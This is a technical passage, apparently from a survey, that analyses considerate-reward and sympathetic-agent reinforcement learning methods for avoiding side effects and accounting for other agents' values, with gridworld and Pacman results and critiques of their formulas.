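In the kitchen experiments, a first cook prepares a meal and a second cook follows. Each loses 1 per step, and the own weight and the care weight are both 1. The researchers compared the expected version with an ordinary learner and with a method that put the first cook's own value functions into the same formula, as if the first cook would have to do the second cook's task itself. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a 2021 workshop version of the same research, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues add that they repeated each experiment ten times and applied no discounting.

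Each cell in the table gives the first cook's extra steps, then the second cook's, relative to the number each would have needed from the initial state if it had considered only its own task.

| What the first cook considers | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward only | 0, cannot finish | 0, cannot finish | 0, cannot finish | 0, 0 |
| Its own future abilities | 1, 0 | 1, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
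| The second cook's value | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, an ordinary learner leaves the fridge open, which ruins the remaining ingredients. The two cooks have the same abilities, so either method of looking ahead teaches the first cook to spend a step closing the door. In Cookies, the second cook needs a hot oven, which takes two steps to heat. The first cook has no use for the oven but turns it on before leaving, which takes one step and saves the second cook two. It would do this at any care weight above 0.5. Under the loss version, it would leave the oven off, because the oven was cold at the start and the second cook would lose nothing.

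The allergic cook in Peanut shows why a method that considers only the agent's own abilities fails. Let *n* be the number of steps a cook needs in a safe kitchen. The first cook has no allergy, so its own value function assigns −*n* to both a cleaned kitchen and a disinfected one. With a care weight of *c*, cleaning scores −1 − *cn* and disinfecting scores −2 − *cn*. Cleaning scores higher by 1 at every care weight, so raising *c* would not correct the mistake. Under the allergic second cook's value function, the cleaned kitchen is worth far less because that cook cannot work in it, and the extra step of disinfecting becomes worthwhile.

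The salt example is a milder case because the considerate agent gives up no more than the comparison agent. In the table, both spend one step putting the salt back. A tall cook has no preference between the shelves, and only the shorter cook's value function differs between them.

These clearly demonstrate the formula, although the first cook's job was easier because it knew for certain what the second cook wanted and could do.

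### A doll and a garden

Another gridworld separates the three versions of the score, much as the ladder example does. Six agents enter one after another from different places. Each wants to play with a doll and leave by its own entrance, and each loses 1 point per step. The first to enter is the learning agent, which has a care weight of 10.

The agent's best policy under the expected version is to put the doll as close as possible to most of the agents. Under the worst-case version, it minimises the distance for the agent who is furthest away. Under the loss version, it leaves the doll where it is, because any move would harm the sixth agent. An agent that considers only its own future value drops the doll at its own entrance, where it could easily find the doll again, and an ordinary learner takes the doll away. Alamdari and colleagues obtained the same five behaviours with a care weight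 of 5.

The garden experiment tests the effect of giving each agent a separate weight. Three agents want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 per step. The shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to the second agent, who loses 20 if someone walks through it. The learning agent gives itself and the third agent a weight of 1. It walks through the garden when its weight for the owner is 0 and goes around when that weight is 1. At a weight of 10, it accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer path.

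The reported numbers are enough to estimate when the fence becomes worthwhile. Suppose the fence prevents only one crossing, by the third agent, and makes that agent take *d* extra steps. The learning agent then gives up 50, the third agent gives up *d*, and the owner is spared 20. Building the fence is worthwhile once 20*c* exceeds 50 + *d*, so the owner's weight, *c*, has to be somewhat above 2.5. This fits the reported behaviour at weights of 1 and 10. The three agents together lose at least 30 more with the fence than without it. At a weight of 10, the learning agent builds it anyway because the designer has made the owner's losses count ten times as much as the others'.

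### When more care makes the group worse off

The same thing happened with only two agents in craft-world, a gridworld based on the video game Minecraft. Each agent enters at the top left and collects wood, a hammer and the only key. It then makes a box in a locked factory and leaves. Every step reduces its reward by 1. The first agent can keep the key or leave it at one of two storage points. It can also carry a spare hammer and extra wood to the factory for the second agent, though leaving the wood reduces its own reward by a further 12.

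The researchers raised the care weight from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01 and trained the first agent afresh at each setting. At 0, it left with the key, and the second agent could not make a box. At low weights above 0, it returned the key, losing little or no reward, and the second agent gained a great deal. As the weight rose further, the first agent began carrying materials for the second and leaving the key near the door the second would use. These favours reduced the first agent's reward by more than they raised the second's, so the average reward of the two fell.

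The form of the reward explains this decline. As with the blocked door, an agent that gives its own reward a weight of 1 will do a favour that lowers its reward by *x* and raises the other agent's by *y* if its care weight *c* is greater than *x*/*y*. The favour lowers their combined reward if *x* is greater than *y*, so the agent will do such a favour only when *c* is above 1. If delivering the wood took the first agent 12 steps and saved the second 8, the first agent would deliver it at any care weight above 1.5, and their combined reward would fall by 4 each time. At a care weight of 1, the agent maximises the sum of the two rewards, so the decline must begin somewhere above 1.

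An agent with a high care weight does what its designer asked for, since a weight of 5 means that one step of the other agent's time is worth five of its own. That may be the right setting if the other agent is a person and the learning agent is a machine whose time matters little. The average weights both agents equally, so it is a poor measure of success for a designer who values one agent's time more than the other's.

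### Two agents and one key

When both agents act at once, there is no final state to hand over, so the preprint uses the step-by-step version of the reward, with possible reward functions in place of value functions:

$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a,s')=w\,r_{\text{own}}(s,a,s')+\sum_i c_i\sum_j P(r_{ij})\,r^{(i)}_j(s,a,s')$$

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this formula in craft-world without the spare materials. The earlier example of two agents and one key comes from this test. The second agent follows a fixed routine. It picks up the key first if it can, then the hammer and the wood. If it has everything except the key, it waits at the storage point near the exit until the first agent brings the key back. The learning agent has three policies worth considering.

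| Learning agent's policy | Own total | Other's total | Score at care weight *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the key and leave with it | −24 | −123 | −24 − 123*c* |
| Use the key, then return it | −25 | −33 | −25 − 33*c* |
| Let the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −33 − 25*c* |

The first two scores are equal at the care weight of 1/90 already given. Letting the other go first scores higher than returning the key when −33 − 25*c* > −25 − 33*c*, which simplifies to *c* > 1. It scores higher than leaving with the key once *c* exceeds 9/98, about 0.09, but between 9/98 and 1, using the key and returning it scores highest.

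The switching point at 1 reflects an even exchange of 8 steps, so the learning agent is indifferent when the weights are equal. The switching point at 1/90 depends instead on the penalty the designer sets for failure. The second agent's total of −123 includes a penalty of 100 for not completing its task. If that penalty were 20, its total would be −43, returning the key would save it 10 points instead of 90, and the switching point would rise to 1/10.

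### An agent that never finishes

The two-stage design has a loophole. The learning agent receives the score for others' values only when it finishes, and those values are often negative, as they are whenever each step is penalized. The agent can therefore avoid the negative score by never finishing.

Suppose the agent loses 1 per step, γ is 0.9, the care weight is 1, and the best final state it can reach has a score of −30. If it takes the final step now, it receives −1 + 0.9 × (−30) = −28. If it walks in circles forever, it receives −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. The agent therefore keeps walking, and the people it should consider never get their turn. A higher care weight makes this worse because it increases the loss the agent avoids by never finishing.

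Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that the problem disappears when there is no discounting (γ = 1), the agent's own reward is negative on every step, and at least one policy is certain to reach a terminal state eventually from any starting point. Every optimal policy under the considerate reward then reaches a terminal state with probability 1.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy has a nonzero chance of never finishing from some state. Because the environment has finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest loss *m* > 0 that the agent suffers on any step. If the agent never finishes, it loses at least *m* on every step, so its total is minus infinity. The score for others cannot offset this, because it is finite and the agent receives it at most once. The policy's expected total is therefore also minus infinity. A terminating policy takes a finite number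 of steps on average, so its expected total is finite. This makes it better than the supposedly optimal policy, which is a contradiction.

The researchers stated this result for the expected version, but it also holds for the worst-case and loss versions because the argument requires only that the score be finite. This requirement matters in practice. Without discounting, a task that has become impossible and gives a reward of -1 per step forever has a value of minus infinity, so a designer has to replace that value with a finite penalty, like the 100 in the key example.

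The other conditions exclude many common designs. A robot may still wait forever if it can wait without penalty or if it earns a reward for each step, like the robot in Bussmann and colleagues' cat experiment. Discounting is standard in reinforcement learning, and with γ = 0.9 the agent in the example above never finishes, even though it is penalized for every step.

### How the method relates to future tasks

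The considerate reward grew out of the future-task method, in which Krakovna and colleagues gave an agent extra reward for its ability to complete a later task. They represented each possible task *i* as a goal state that is worth 1 when the agent reaches it, and gave the task a probability *pᵢ*. They read 1 − γ as the chance that the current task ends at any given step, and so paid this fraction of the bonus on ordinary steps and the whole of it at the end:

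$$r_{\text{future}}(s,a,s')=\begin{cases} r_{\text{own}}(s,a,s')+\beta(1-\gamma)\sum_i p_i V^*_i(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal}\\ r_{\text{own}}(s,a,s')+\beta\sum_i p_i V^*_i(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal}\end{cases}$$

*Vᵢ\** is the value of task *i* to the learning agent itself if it acts optimally, and β is the weight of the bonus.

Without discounting, 1 − γ is zero, so the bonus on ordinary steps vanishes. The remaining reward is the expected version of the considerate reward, with *w* = 1, *c* = β, and a list of value functions that contains only the *Vᵢ\**. If several tasks share a value function, its probability is the sum of theirs. The future-task method is therefore a special case of the considerate reward in which every value function on the list belongs to the learning agent itself.

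The loss version matches a refinement of the future-task method in the same way. To stop the agent from gaining by interfering with other events, Krakovna and colleagues compared its abilities with those it would have had in a reference state. In a deterministic environment, this comparison reduces to taking the lower of the two values, as the loss version does. Their reference state, however, was the result of a default policy such as doing nothing.

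Krakovna and colleagues defined the value of a goal as the average of γ^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps needed to reach it, and required γ to be below 1. The two formulas coincide when γ is 1, which this requirement excludes. At that setting, a goal 3 steps away and a goal 300 steps away both have a value of 1, so the bonus measures only whether the agent can still reach them. With discounting, neither formula is a special case of the other. The comparison method in the kitchen experiments penalized every step, so it could account for inconvenience that an undiscounted future-task bonus would miss.

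### Where the value functions come from

In most of these experiments, the researchers first trained the other agents, then recorded their value functions and gave these functions to the learning agent. The results therefore show what an agent would do with correct information about others, but not how it would get that information. Alamdari and colleagues describe this as a main limitation, writing that they have not addressed how to acquire a realistic distribution over other agents' value functions, or how to represent it and calculate with it.

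They also warn that an agent with the wrong distribution may do more harm by trying to help than one that ignores others. In the kitchen, a robot that wrongly expects someone to bake would heat an oven that nobody needs. The loss version offers no reward for such favours, but an agent using it can still misjudge what counts as a loss.

The researchers suggest several sources for the distribution, including observation of the environment over time, simulation and crowdsourcing. They also propose that the designer test the finished policy in many varied simulations before using it, much as engineers test safety-critical software. They tried none of these ideas. The approach replaces one difficult specification with another, since a designer who could not list every vase and wall socket must now describe what everyone in the building wants. The new task is easier in one way, because a value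 function learned from a person's behaviour could cover objects the designer never thought of.

### From one considerate agent to many stakeholders

In a later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) apply the considerate reward to pluralistic alignment, the aim of making AI systems fit diverse human values instead of a single set. They report no new experiments. Their main addition is to define a pluralistically aligned agent as one that pursues its own goals in a way that contributes to the social welfare of the whole group. Where people's welfare depends on achieving their goals, the agent should also preserve their ability to achieve them. It need not conform to anyone's preferences or to social norms, although contributing to the group's welfare will often lead it to do so.

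This definition requires more than the earlier aim of avoiding negative side effects. A robot that leaves everything as it found it causes no such effects, but it may do nothing for the group's welfare. The expected version of the score fits the new definition better than the loss version does, but it also carries a greater risk of misguided help.

Alamdari and colleagues extend separate care weights from individuals to subgroups and suggest other ways to combine people's interests. One is the generalized Gini rule, which ranks people by how well they are expected to do and gives the most weight to the lowest-ranked person. A designer can set the weights anywhere between a plain average and concern only for the worst-off person. In the ladder example, with three weights that add up to 1, the robot moves the ladder from Ann and Ben's side to the halfway point once the weight on the worst-off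 person exceeds 0.375. They also suggest letting the members of a subgroup vote on outcomes and deriving a collective value function from the result. If the vote used only each member's ranking of the outcomes, their values would not need to be on the same scale.

A series of decisions can sometimes satisfy everyone when no single decision can. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) propose "temporal pluralism", in which a system serves different people's values at different times. They score a whole history of states and actions. One function measures how well each person has fared so far, a filter selects which moments count, and another function combines the results.

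In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners it counts how often each friend has had their preferred food so far, and the final score is the product of all these counts. With two friends and twenty dinners, alternating between their favourites gives counts of 5 and 5 after ten dinners and 10 and 10 after twenty, so the score is 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500. Booking one friend's favourite ten times and then the other's ten times gives counts of 10 and 0, then 10 and 10, so the score is 0. A score based only on the final counts would rate the two schedules as equal. A score that multiplied the counts after every dinner would be 0 for any schedule, because after the first dinner one friend has not yet had their favourite.

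The considerate reward cannot make this distinction because it depends only on the state in which the agent finishes. An agent that takes turns has to remember who has already had one. Klassen and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which a reinforcement learner with an explicit memory could handle some such fairness measures, but say more research is needed.

They also note that a fixed list of value functions does not account for changes in people's preferences, which an AI system can influence. Because a group with similar tastes is easier to satisfy, a system rewarded for satisfying everyone may have an incentive to make people more alike. In related work, *Epistemic Side Effects* (McIlraith, 2023) considers an agent's effects on what others know or believe. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) applies the question of changing preferences to the people who evaluate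 AI systems. Criteria that represent the range of views in one group of evaluators may not do so in another, and the paper leaves this problem open.

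## The sympathetic agent: inferring another's rewards from its behaviour

The considerate agent works only if a designer can say what other people value. In a 2022 conference paper, Senadeera and colleagues removed this requirement. Their agent watches the other agent act, infers which rewards would explain its actions, and adds those rewards to its own. It recalculates the weight on the other agent's rewards at every action, whereas earlier designs kept it constant.

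Rossi's master's thesis, *Opponent Modelling using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (academic year 2019–2020), had already trained a deep Q-learning agent on a fixed, weighted combination of its own rewards and those it inferred for its opponent. A designer could set the weights to make the agent cooperate with its opponent or exploit it, and cooperation was easier to produce. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies cooperation between agents that cannot observe each other's rewards.

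In Senadeera and colleagues' setting, the two agents take turns, and the learning agent sees the other's states and actions but not its rewards. The researchers assume that the learning agent can complete its own task in at least one way that helps the other agent or avoids harming it.

### From actions to rewards

The inference method comes from *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013). It splits the problem into a classification step and a regression step, so the program doesn't have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each reward function it considers.

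In the classification step, a neural network learns to predict the other agent's action in each state. It gives every action a score, Q̂_other, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\hat{Q}_{\text{other}}(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\hat{Q}_{\text{other}}(s,a')}}$$

If two actions have scores of 3 and 1, the network predicts the first with probability 0.88. The method treats these scores as if they were the other agent's Q-values.

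The regression step uses the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Rearranging it gives the reward:

$$\hat{r}_{\text{other}}=\hat{Q}_{\text{other}}(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}\hat{Q}_{\text{other}}(s',a')$$

Here *s′* is the state after both agents have moved. If the chosen action scores 3, the best action in *s′* scores 5, and γ is 0.9, the estimated reward is 3 − 0.9 × 5 = −1.5.

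The designer lists a few events, such as eating a pellet or taking a step, and the regression finds the weight for each event that best fits the estimates. The program keeps these weights instead of a separate reward for every state. The regression uses each distinct transition only once, so that common transitions do not dominate the fit.

Both agents share this list of events. The designer still has to anticipate what might matter to others, because the program could discover that a cat values its food bowl only if food bowls were on the list. *Empathetic Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, 2022), a summary of the doctoral research behind the method, acknowledges that people probably have a much larger range of preferences than a shared list can hold.

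Klein and colleagues proved that the observed behaviour is close to optimal for the reward function their method finds, but the other agent's actual reward function may be different. Adding 100 to every score in the example leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. But it changes the estimated reward from −1.5 to 103 − 0.9 × 105 = 8.5.

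*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) applies a similar division into classification and regression to a family of models in which better actions are more likely but not certain.

### Rescaling the inferred rewards

The inferred weights come out on an arbitrary scale. Senadeera and colleagues multiply them all by a factor *L*, which makes their absolute values add up to the same total as those of the learning agent's own weights:

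$$L=\frac{\sum_k |r_k|}{\sum_k |\hat{r}_{\text{other},k}|}$$

They chose this method for its simplicity. It fixes the total but not how the total is divided among events, so a mistakenly large weight on one event leaves less for the others.

It also ties the other agent's interests to unrelated parts of the learning agent's reward. In the Pacman experiment below, the learning agent's weights are 10, 100, −500, 50 and −1, and their absolute values add up to 661. If the designer doubled the penalty of 500 for Pacman's death, the total would be 1,161, and the ghost's rescaled rewards would all grow by 76% even though nothing about the ghost had changed.

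### A selfishness weight for each situation

The agent learns from a sympathetic reward, which is a weighted average of the two rewards:

$$r_{\text{symp}}=\beta\,r_{\text{own}}+(1-\beta)\,L\,\hat{r}_{\text{other}}$$

The selfishness β works as it does in Empathic DQN, except that it depends on the state and the action:

$$\beta(s_t,a_t)=\operatorname{sigmoid}(c\rho)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\rho}}$$

In this formula, *c* is a sensitivity that the designer chooses, and not the care weight, for which earlier formulas use the same letter. The quantity ρ (rho) compares how well off the two agents are after the learning agent has moved. To calculate it, the program estimates the best value each agent can obtain from the new state and subtracts the learning agent's from the other's. It then divides the difference by the largest difference, ignoring signs, that any of the learning agent's available actions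 could have produced:

$$\rho=\frac{D(s_{t+1})}{\max_{\tilde{s}}|D(\tilde{s})|},\qquad D(s)=\max_{a'}\hat{Q}_{\text{other}}(s,a')-\max_{a'}Q_{\text{self}}(s,a')$$

Here *s̃* ranges over the possible next states, which a separate network, the state-prediction model, learns to predict. The learning agent also needs two sets of Q-values. It uses Q_self, trained only on its own reward, for comparison, and a second set, trained on the sympathetic reward, to choose its actions.

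This table shows the calculation for a Pacman with three possible moves and a sensitivity of 1. The values are invented.

| Pacman's move | Ghost's value | Pacman's value | Difference | ρ | Selfishness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the ghost | 30 | −50 | 80 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Stand still | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Away from the ghost | −10 | 30 | −40 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The further ahead the ghost is, the more weight Pacman gives its own reward. Senadeera and colleagues designed the rule this way so that the agent can protect itself, rather than being "overly sympathetic" when an action greatly benefits the other agent but badly harms the learning agent, as when a predator is about to eat it. With a constant weight, the predator's benefit from eating the agent would count as much as any other benefit.

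Other researchers have kept the weight constant. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) tries to infer how altruistic each agent in a group already is, and assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone it meets.

### Pacman and the ghost

In the first experiment, the learning agent is Pacman and the other agent is a ghost. Each turn, the ghost pursues Pacman with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves at random. Pacman earns a reward of 10 for each pellet and 100 for finishing them all. It loses 500 if the ghost catches it, and 1 on any step that brings no other reward. A power pellet lets Pacman harm the ghost for a limited time. Harming the ghost earns 50 and sends it back to its start, so an ordinary learner has an incentive to hunt it.

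Using mazes of three sizes and a sensitivity of 1, Senadeera and colleagues compared the sympathetic Pacman with a selfish one, a fully altruistic one and several with a constant selfishness weight. In all three mazes, the sympathetic Pacman won often and harmed the ghost less than the selfish one did. Some constant weights achieved this too, but with others Pacman rarely won or did a lot of harm. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the changing weight saves a designer from searching for a good constant than that it outperforms the best constant. The designer still has to choose the sensitivity, although in Pacman the results hardly depended on it, except at zero.

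More surprisingly, the sympathetic Pacman won more often than the selfish one and collected more reward. The selfish Pacman was trained to maximise that same reward, so if it had found the best available policy, no other agent could have collected more on average. It must have learned its task incompletely, and something must have made learning easier for the sympathetic agent.

Senadeera and colleagues speculate that sympathy leads to a simpler policy. The sympathetic Pacman can learn to always avoid the ghost, while the selfish one has to learn when to flee and when to attack. This is plausible, but the rewards Pacman inferred suggest another possibility.

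| Event | Pacman's own reward | Ghost's inferred reward, Tiny maze | Ghost's inferred reward, Small maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman eats a pellet | 10 | −29 ± 14 | −17 ± 20 |
| Pacman wins | 100 | −14 ± 18 | −17 ± 21 |
| Pacman harms the ghost | 50 | −290 ± 29 | −150 ± 38 |
| The ghost kills Pacman | −500 | 28 ± 10 | 75 ± 14 |
| A step with no other event | −1 | −257 ± 26 | −224 ± 28 |

The signs of the inferred rewards are sensible, since the ghost appears to dislike harm and to like catching Pacman, but their sizes are much less sensible. In the Tiny maze, the ghost's inferred dislike of an uneventful step is almost as large as its dislike of being harmed, and in the Small maze it is larger. A ghost that hurries towards Pacman may want to catch it or may dislike every step on the way, and the method attributed most of the hurry to its dislike of the steps.

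Pacman then learns from these weights as if they were real. The next table shows its calculated reward for single events in the Tiny maze. The last column uses the average selfishness that Senadeera and colleagues report for harming the ghost (0.27) and for Pacman's death (0.86), and an assumed value of 0.5 for the other two events.

| Event | Selfish | Constant selfishness of 0.5 | Changing selfishness |
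|---|---|---|---|
| Uneventful step | −1 | −129 | −129 |
| Pacman eats a pellet | 10 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Pacman harms the ghost | 50 | −120 | −198 |
| The ghost kills Pacman | −500 | −236 | −426 |

Eating a pellet is 11 points better than an uneventful step for a selfish Pacman and about 120 points better for a sympathetic one. The sympathetic Pacman therefore has a strong incentive to clear the maze without wasting moves, which could raise its win rate whether or not its policy is simpler. The same incentive could reduce harm, because chasing a ghost takes steps on which Pacman eats nothing. Researchers could test this by retraining the agent with the ghost's step weight set to zero.

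The calculation also partly supports the changing weight. With selfishness fixed at 0.5, harming the ghost scores 9 points better than an uneventful step, so the sympathetic reward would favour the harm it was meant to prevent. With the changing weight, harm scores 69 points worse than an uneventful step. This may be why a sensitivity of zero, which fixes selfishness at 0.5, was the only setting that gave different behaviour.

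The argument about self-protection looks weaker on these numbers. The ghost's inferred gain from killing Pacman is only 28, against Pacman's loss of 500, so any constant selfishness above about 0.05 would keep Pacman from sacrificing itself for the ghost's benefit. The step weight is a larger danger, because death ends the game and so prevents further steps. Dying scores better than two uneventful steps at a constant selfishness of 0.5, and better than four even with the changing selfishness. The changing selfishness does protect Pacman, but mostly from a side effect of Pacman's own faulty inference.

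### A re-test in new games

The same group tested the sympathetic agent again in 2024 while developing another method. In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues trained it in four gridworlds. In two of them, the learning agent could step on a button to open a door for the other agent. In the other two, the agents could harm each other, and the button gave the learning agent a temporary advantage.

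| Game | Measure | Selfish agent | Sympathetic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1 | Opened the door | 0.44 ± 0.15 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| | Won | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.93 ± 0.05 |
| Assistive 2 | Opened the door | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.17 ± 0.10 |
| | Won | 0.89 ± 0.08 | 0.92 ± 0.06 |
| Adversarial 1 | Harmed the other | 0.50 ± 0.15 | 0.45 ± 0.15 |
| | Won | 0.46 ± 0.15 | 0.26 ± 0.13 |
| Adversarial 2 | Harmed the other | 0.29 ± 0.13 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
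| | Won | 0.73 ± 0.13 | 0.31 ± 0.14 |

Sympathy clearly helped in the first assistive game and reduced harm in the second adversarial game, but it lowered the win rate in both adversarial games. The second adversarial game is the closer match to Pacman because its other agent wants only to harm the learner, yet the win rate there fell from 0.73 to 0.31. The higher win rate with sympathy in Pacman was therefore probably peculiar to that experiment.

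In Adversarial 1, the agent failed to infer that the other disliked harm, and again assigned it a strong dislike of taking a step. In the preprint of *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2023) blamed the rescaling for making the weights on steps and button presses ten or more times too large relative to the rest. But rescaling multiplies every inferred weight by the same number and leaves their ratios unchanged, so the imbalance must already exist in the inferred rewards. The rescaling then fixes the total, so the inflated step weight takes up most of it and leaves little for harm.

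### Two doors

The original paper also included two gridworlds in which the agents could not harm each other. Each agent collects pellets of its own colour. The learning agent earns 10 for each of its pellets and 5 for finishing them all, and loses 1 per move. Only the learning agent can open a closed door, and it loses another 1 for doing so. In Gridworld 1 the other agent is locked in and cannot reach any of its pellets. In Gridworld 2 it can move around, but one of its pellets is behind the door. The game ends when the learning agent has collected all its own pellets or the agents have made 1,000 moves between them.

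A selfish agent has no reason to open the door in either gridworld. The sympathetic agent finished its own task and opened the door in both, though somewhat less often in Gridworld 2. Some agents with constant selfishness opened the door more often than the sympathetic agent but won fewer games. The sensitivity mattered more here than in Pacman, and raising it led to more door opening and fewer wins.

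| Event | Other's inferred reward, Gridworld 1 | Other's inferred reward, Gridworld 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The other eats a pellet | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 0.7 |
| The learning agent eats a pellet | −1.7 ± 0.5 | −3.3 ± 0.8 |
| Door | 10.8 ± 1.3 | −2.3 ± 0.9 |
| Step | −1.9 ± 0.6 | −4.2 ± 0.8 |

In Gridworld 1, the inferred value of an open door is nine times that of a pellet, although the door is useful to the other agent only because it leads to pellets. This mistake is harmless because it gives the learning agent a strong reason to open the door. In Gridworld 2, the inferred value of the door is negative. Senadeera and colleagues explain that the other agent may be anywhere when the door opens, so the benefit comes later. They attribute the door's opening in that gridworld to the positive weight on the other agent's pellets.

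That explanation is hard to reconcile with the weights. The door event in Gridworld 1 occurs once, when the door opens, but in Gridworld 2 it lasts as long as the door is open. The other agent would therefore lose 2.3 on every step after the door opens, and after two steps it would have lost more than the 3.2 it gains from one extra pellet. The result would make sense if the step event did not count while the door event was active, because opening the door would then reduce the loss per step from 4.2 to 2.3. The learning agent would then have opened the door for a reason unrelated to the pellets.

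The inferred dislike of the learning agent's pellets does more damage. In Gridworld 2, eating one of its own pellets changes the agent's sympathetic reward by 10β − 3.3(1 − β), where β is its selfishness. This is 3.35 when selfishness is 0.5, but negative when selfishness is below about 0.25. A sensitivity of 1 should keep selfishness above 0.27, so the agent still has a small incentive to eat. With a sensitivity of 3, selfishness can fall to 0.05, and the agent is then penalised for eating its own pellets. Senadeera and colleagues attribute the lower win rate to this combination of a negative weight and low selfishness.

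The inferred dislike may be partly correct, because the game ends when the learning agent eats its last pellet, and the other agent then loses its chance to collect more. But that would apply only to the last pellet, and the program cannot represent the difference because it uses one weight for all of them.

Senadeera and colleagues say that selfishness was below 0.5 when the agent opened the door, which gave more weight to the other's rewards. But their figures for Gridworld 2 are 0.56 and 0.57 at sensitivities of 0.5 and 1, and 0.11 and 0.01 at sensitivities of 3 and 5. Raising the sensitivity moves selfishness further from 0.5 without changing which side it is on, so ρ must have changed sign between sensitivities of 1 and 3. This means that agents trained with different sensitivities made opposite estimates of who was better off once the door was open.

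### A selfishness that should be impossible

The average selfishness weight of 0.86 reported for Pacman's death is too high for the intended range of ρ. If ρ lies between −1 and 1, a sensitivity of 1 limits selfishness to sigmoid(1) = 0.731. To give 0.86, ρ must have been about ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.8.

| Sensitivity | Highest possible selfishness | Reported selfishness at Pacman's death | Implied ρ |
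|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.86 ± 0.02 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.98 ± 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.99 ± 0.05 | 0.9 |

The excess is within the reported spread at a sensitivity of 3, but not at 0.5 or 1. If the program followed the published formula, the error must come from the state-prediction model. The top of the fraction uses the state that actually occurred, and the bottom uses the largest difference among the predicted states. With accurate predictions, the actual state would be one of the predicted ones, so the fraction could not exceed 1. A ρ of 1.8 means the actual difference between the ghost's position and Pacman's was 1.8 times the largest one the model had predicted for any move. The model therefore underestimated the danger in the situation where the weighting rule is supposed to protect the agent, possibly because Pacman dies at most once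 per game, which gives the model few examples to learn from.

Senadeera and colleagues note that the range of ρ depends on a well-trained model, and report that their approach tolerates some model error. In this case the error helped Pacman, because it made the agent more selfish as the ghost closed in. An error in the other direction would not help. If the true difference is 40 but the model wrongly predicts that another move would produce a difference of 400, ρ falls to 0.1 and selfishness to 0.52, so the agent gives its own death only slightly more weight than the ghost's gain from eating it.

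### Who is worse off and who is harmed

Even with perfect predictions, ρ measures which agent is better off after an action, not how much the action changed things for either of them. The rule compares the two agents' prospects from the next state onwards. When Pacman harms the ghost, the harm has already happened by that state and the ghost is back at its starting point. Pacman's selfishness is low (0.27) and it gives the ghost's reward more weight because it is now ahead, not because it harmed the ghost.

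In the blocked-door example from the first section, the robot took the long route, which spared its neighbour a loss of 10, whenever its care weight was above 0.2. If the blockage is brief and leaves the neighbour's later prospects unchanged, ρ is the same for both routes, and the selfishness formula corresponds to a care weight of (1 − β)/β = e^(−*c*ρ).

| Sensitivity | Neighbour's prospects | ρ | Selfishness | Equivalent care weight | Robot's route |
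|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better than the robot's | 1 | 0.73 | 0.37 | long |
| 1 | Worse than the robot's | −1 | 0.27 | 2.7 | long |
| 3 | Better than the robot's | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | short |
| 3 | Worse than the robot's | −1 | 0.05 | 20 | long |

The harm to the neighbour is 10 in every row. With a sensitivity of 3, the robot spares a worse-off neighbour but blocks the door of a better-off one. At the recommended sensitivity of 1, it spares both. The rule is then fairly mild, since an accurate prediction model keeps the equivalent care weight between 0.37 and 2.7, but the robot would still impose a loss of 10 on a better-off neighbour to avoid losing 4 itself.

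Favouring whoever is worse off is a different aim from protecting people from harm, because a person who is doing well can still object to being hurt. Some people would defend a rule that favours the worse off, and one version of the considerate agent follows such a rule. In the sympathetic agent, a judgement about fairness determines how much any harm counts. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines separate models of altruism and fairness in the agent's reward.

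The division in the formula for ρ causes another problem. If the neighbour will be ahead by 1 point whatever the robot does, ρ is 1, just as it would be if the neighbour were ahead by 1,000. If the robot also had a move available that would put the neighbour ahead by 1,000, ρ for its other moves would drop to 0.001 and selfishness to 0.50. An option the robot never takes can therefore change how much it cares about the consequences of the options it does take.

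The comparison also relies on the two agents' values having a common scale and a common zero. Senadeera and colleagues assume the two sets of rewards are in a comparable range, but they apply the factor *L* only to the rewards and not to the Q-values in ρ. The zero is a bigger problem because the other agent's Q-values come from the classification step, where adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. In the formula for ρ, adding 100 could make a ghost that counts as worse off than Pacman count as better off, and nothing in the ghost's behaviour would show which is right. The group's next design, EMOTE, estimates the other agent's values with the learning agent's own value function, partly to put the two on a similar scale.

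## EMOTE and self-imagination: learning to take the other's perspective

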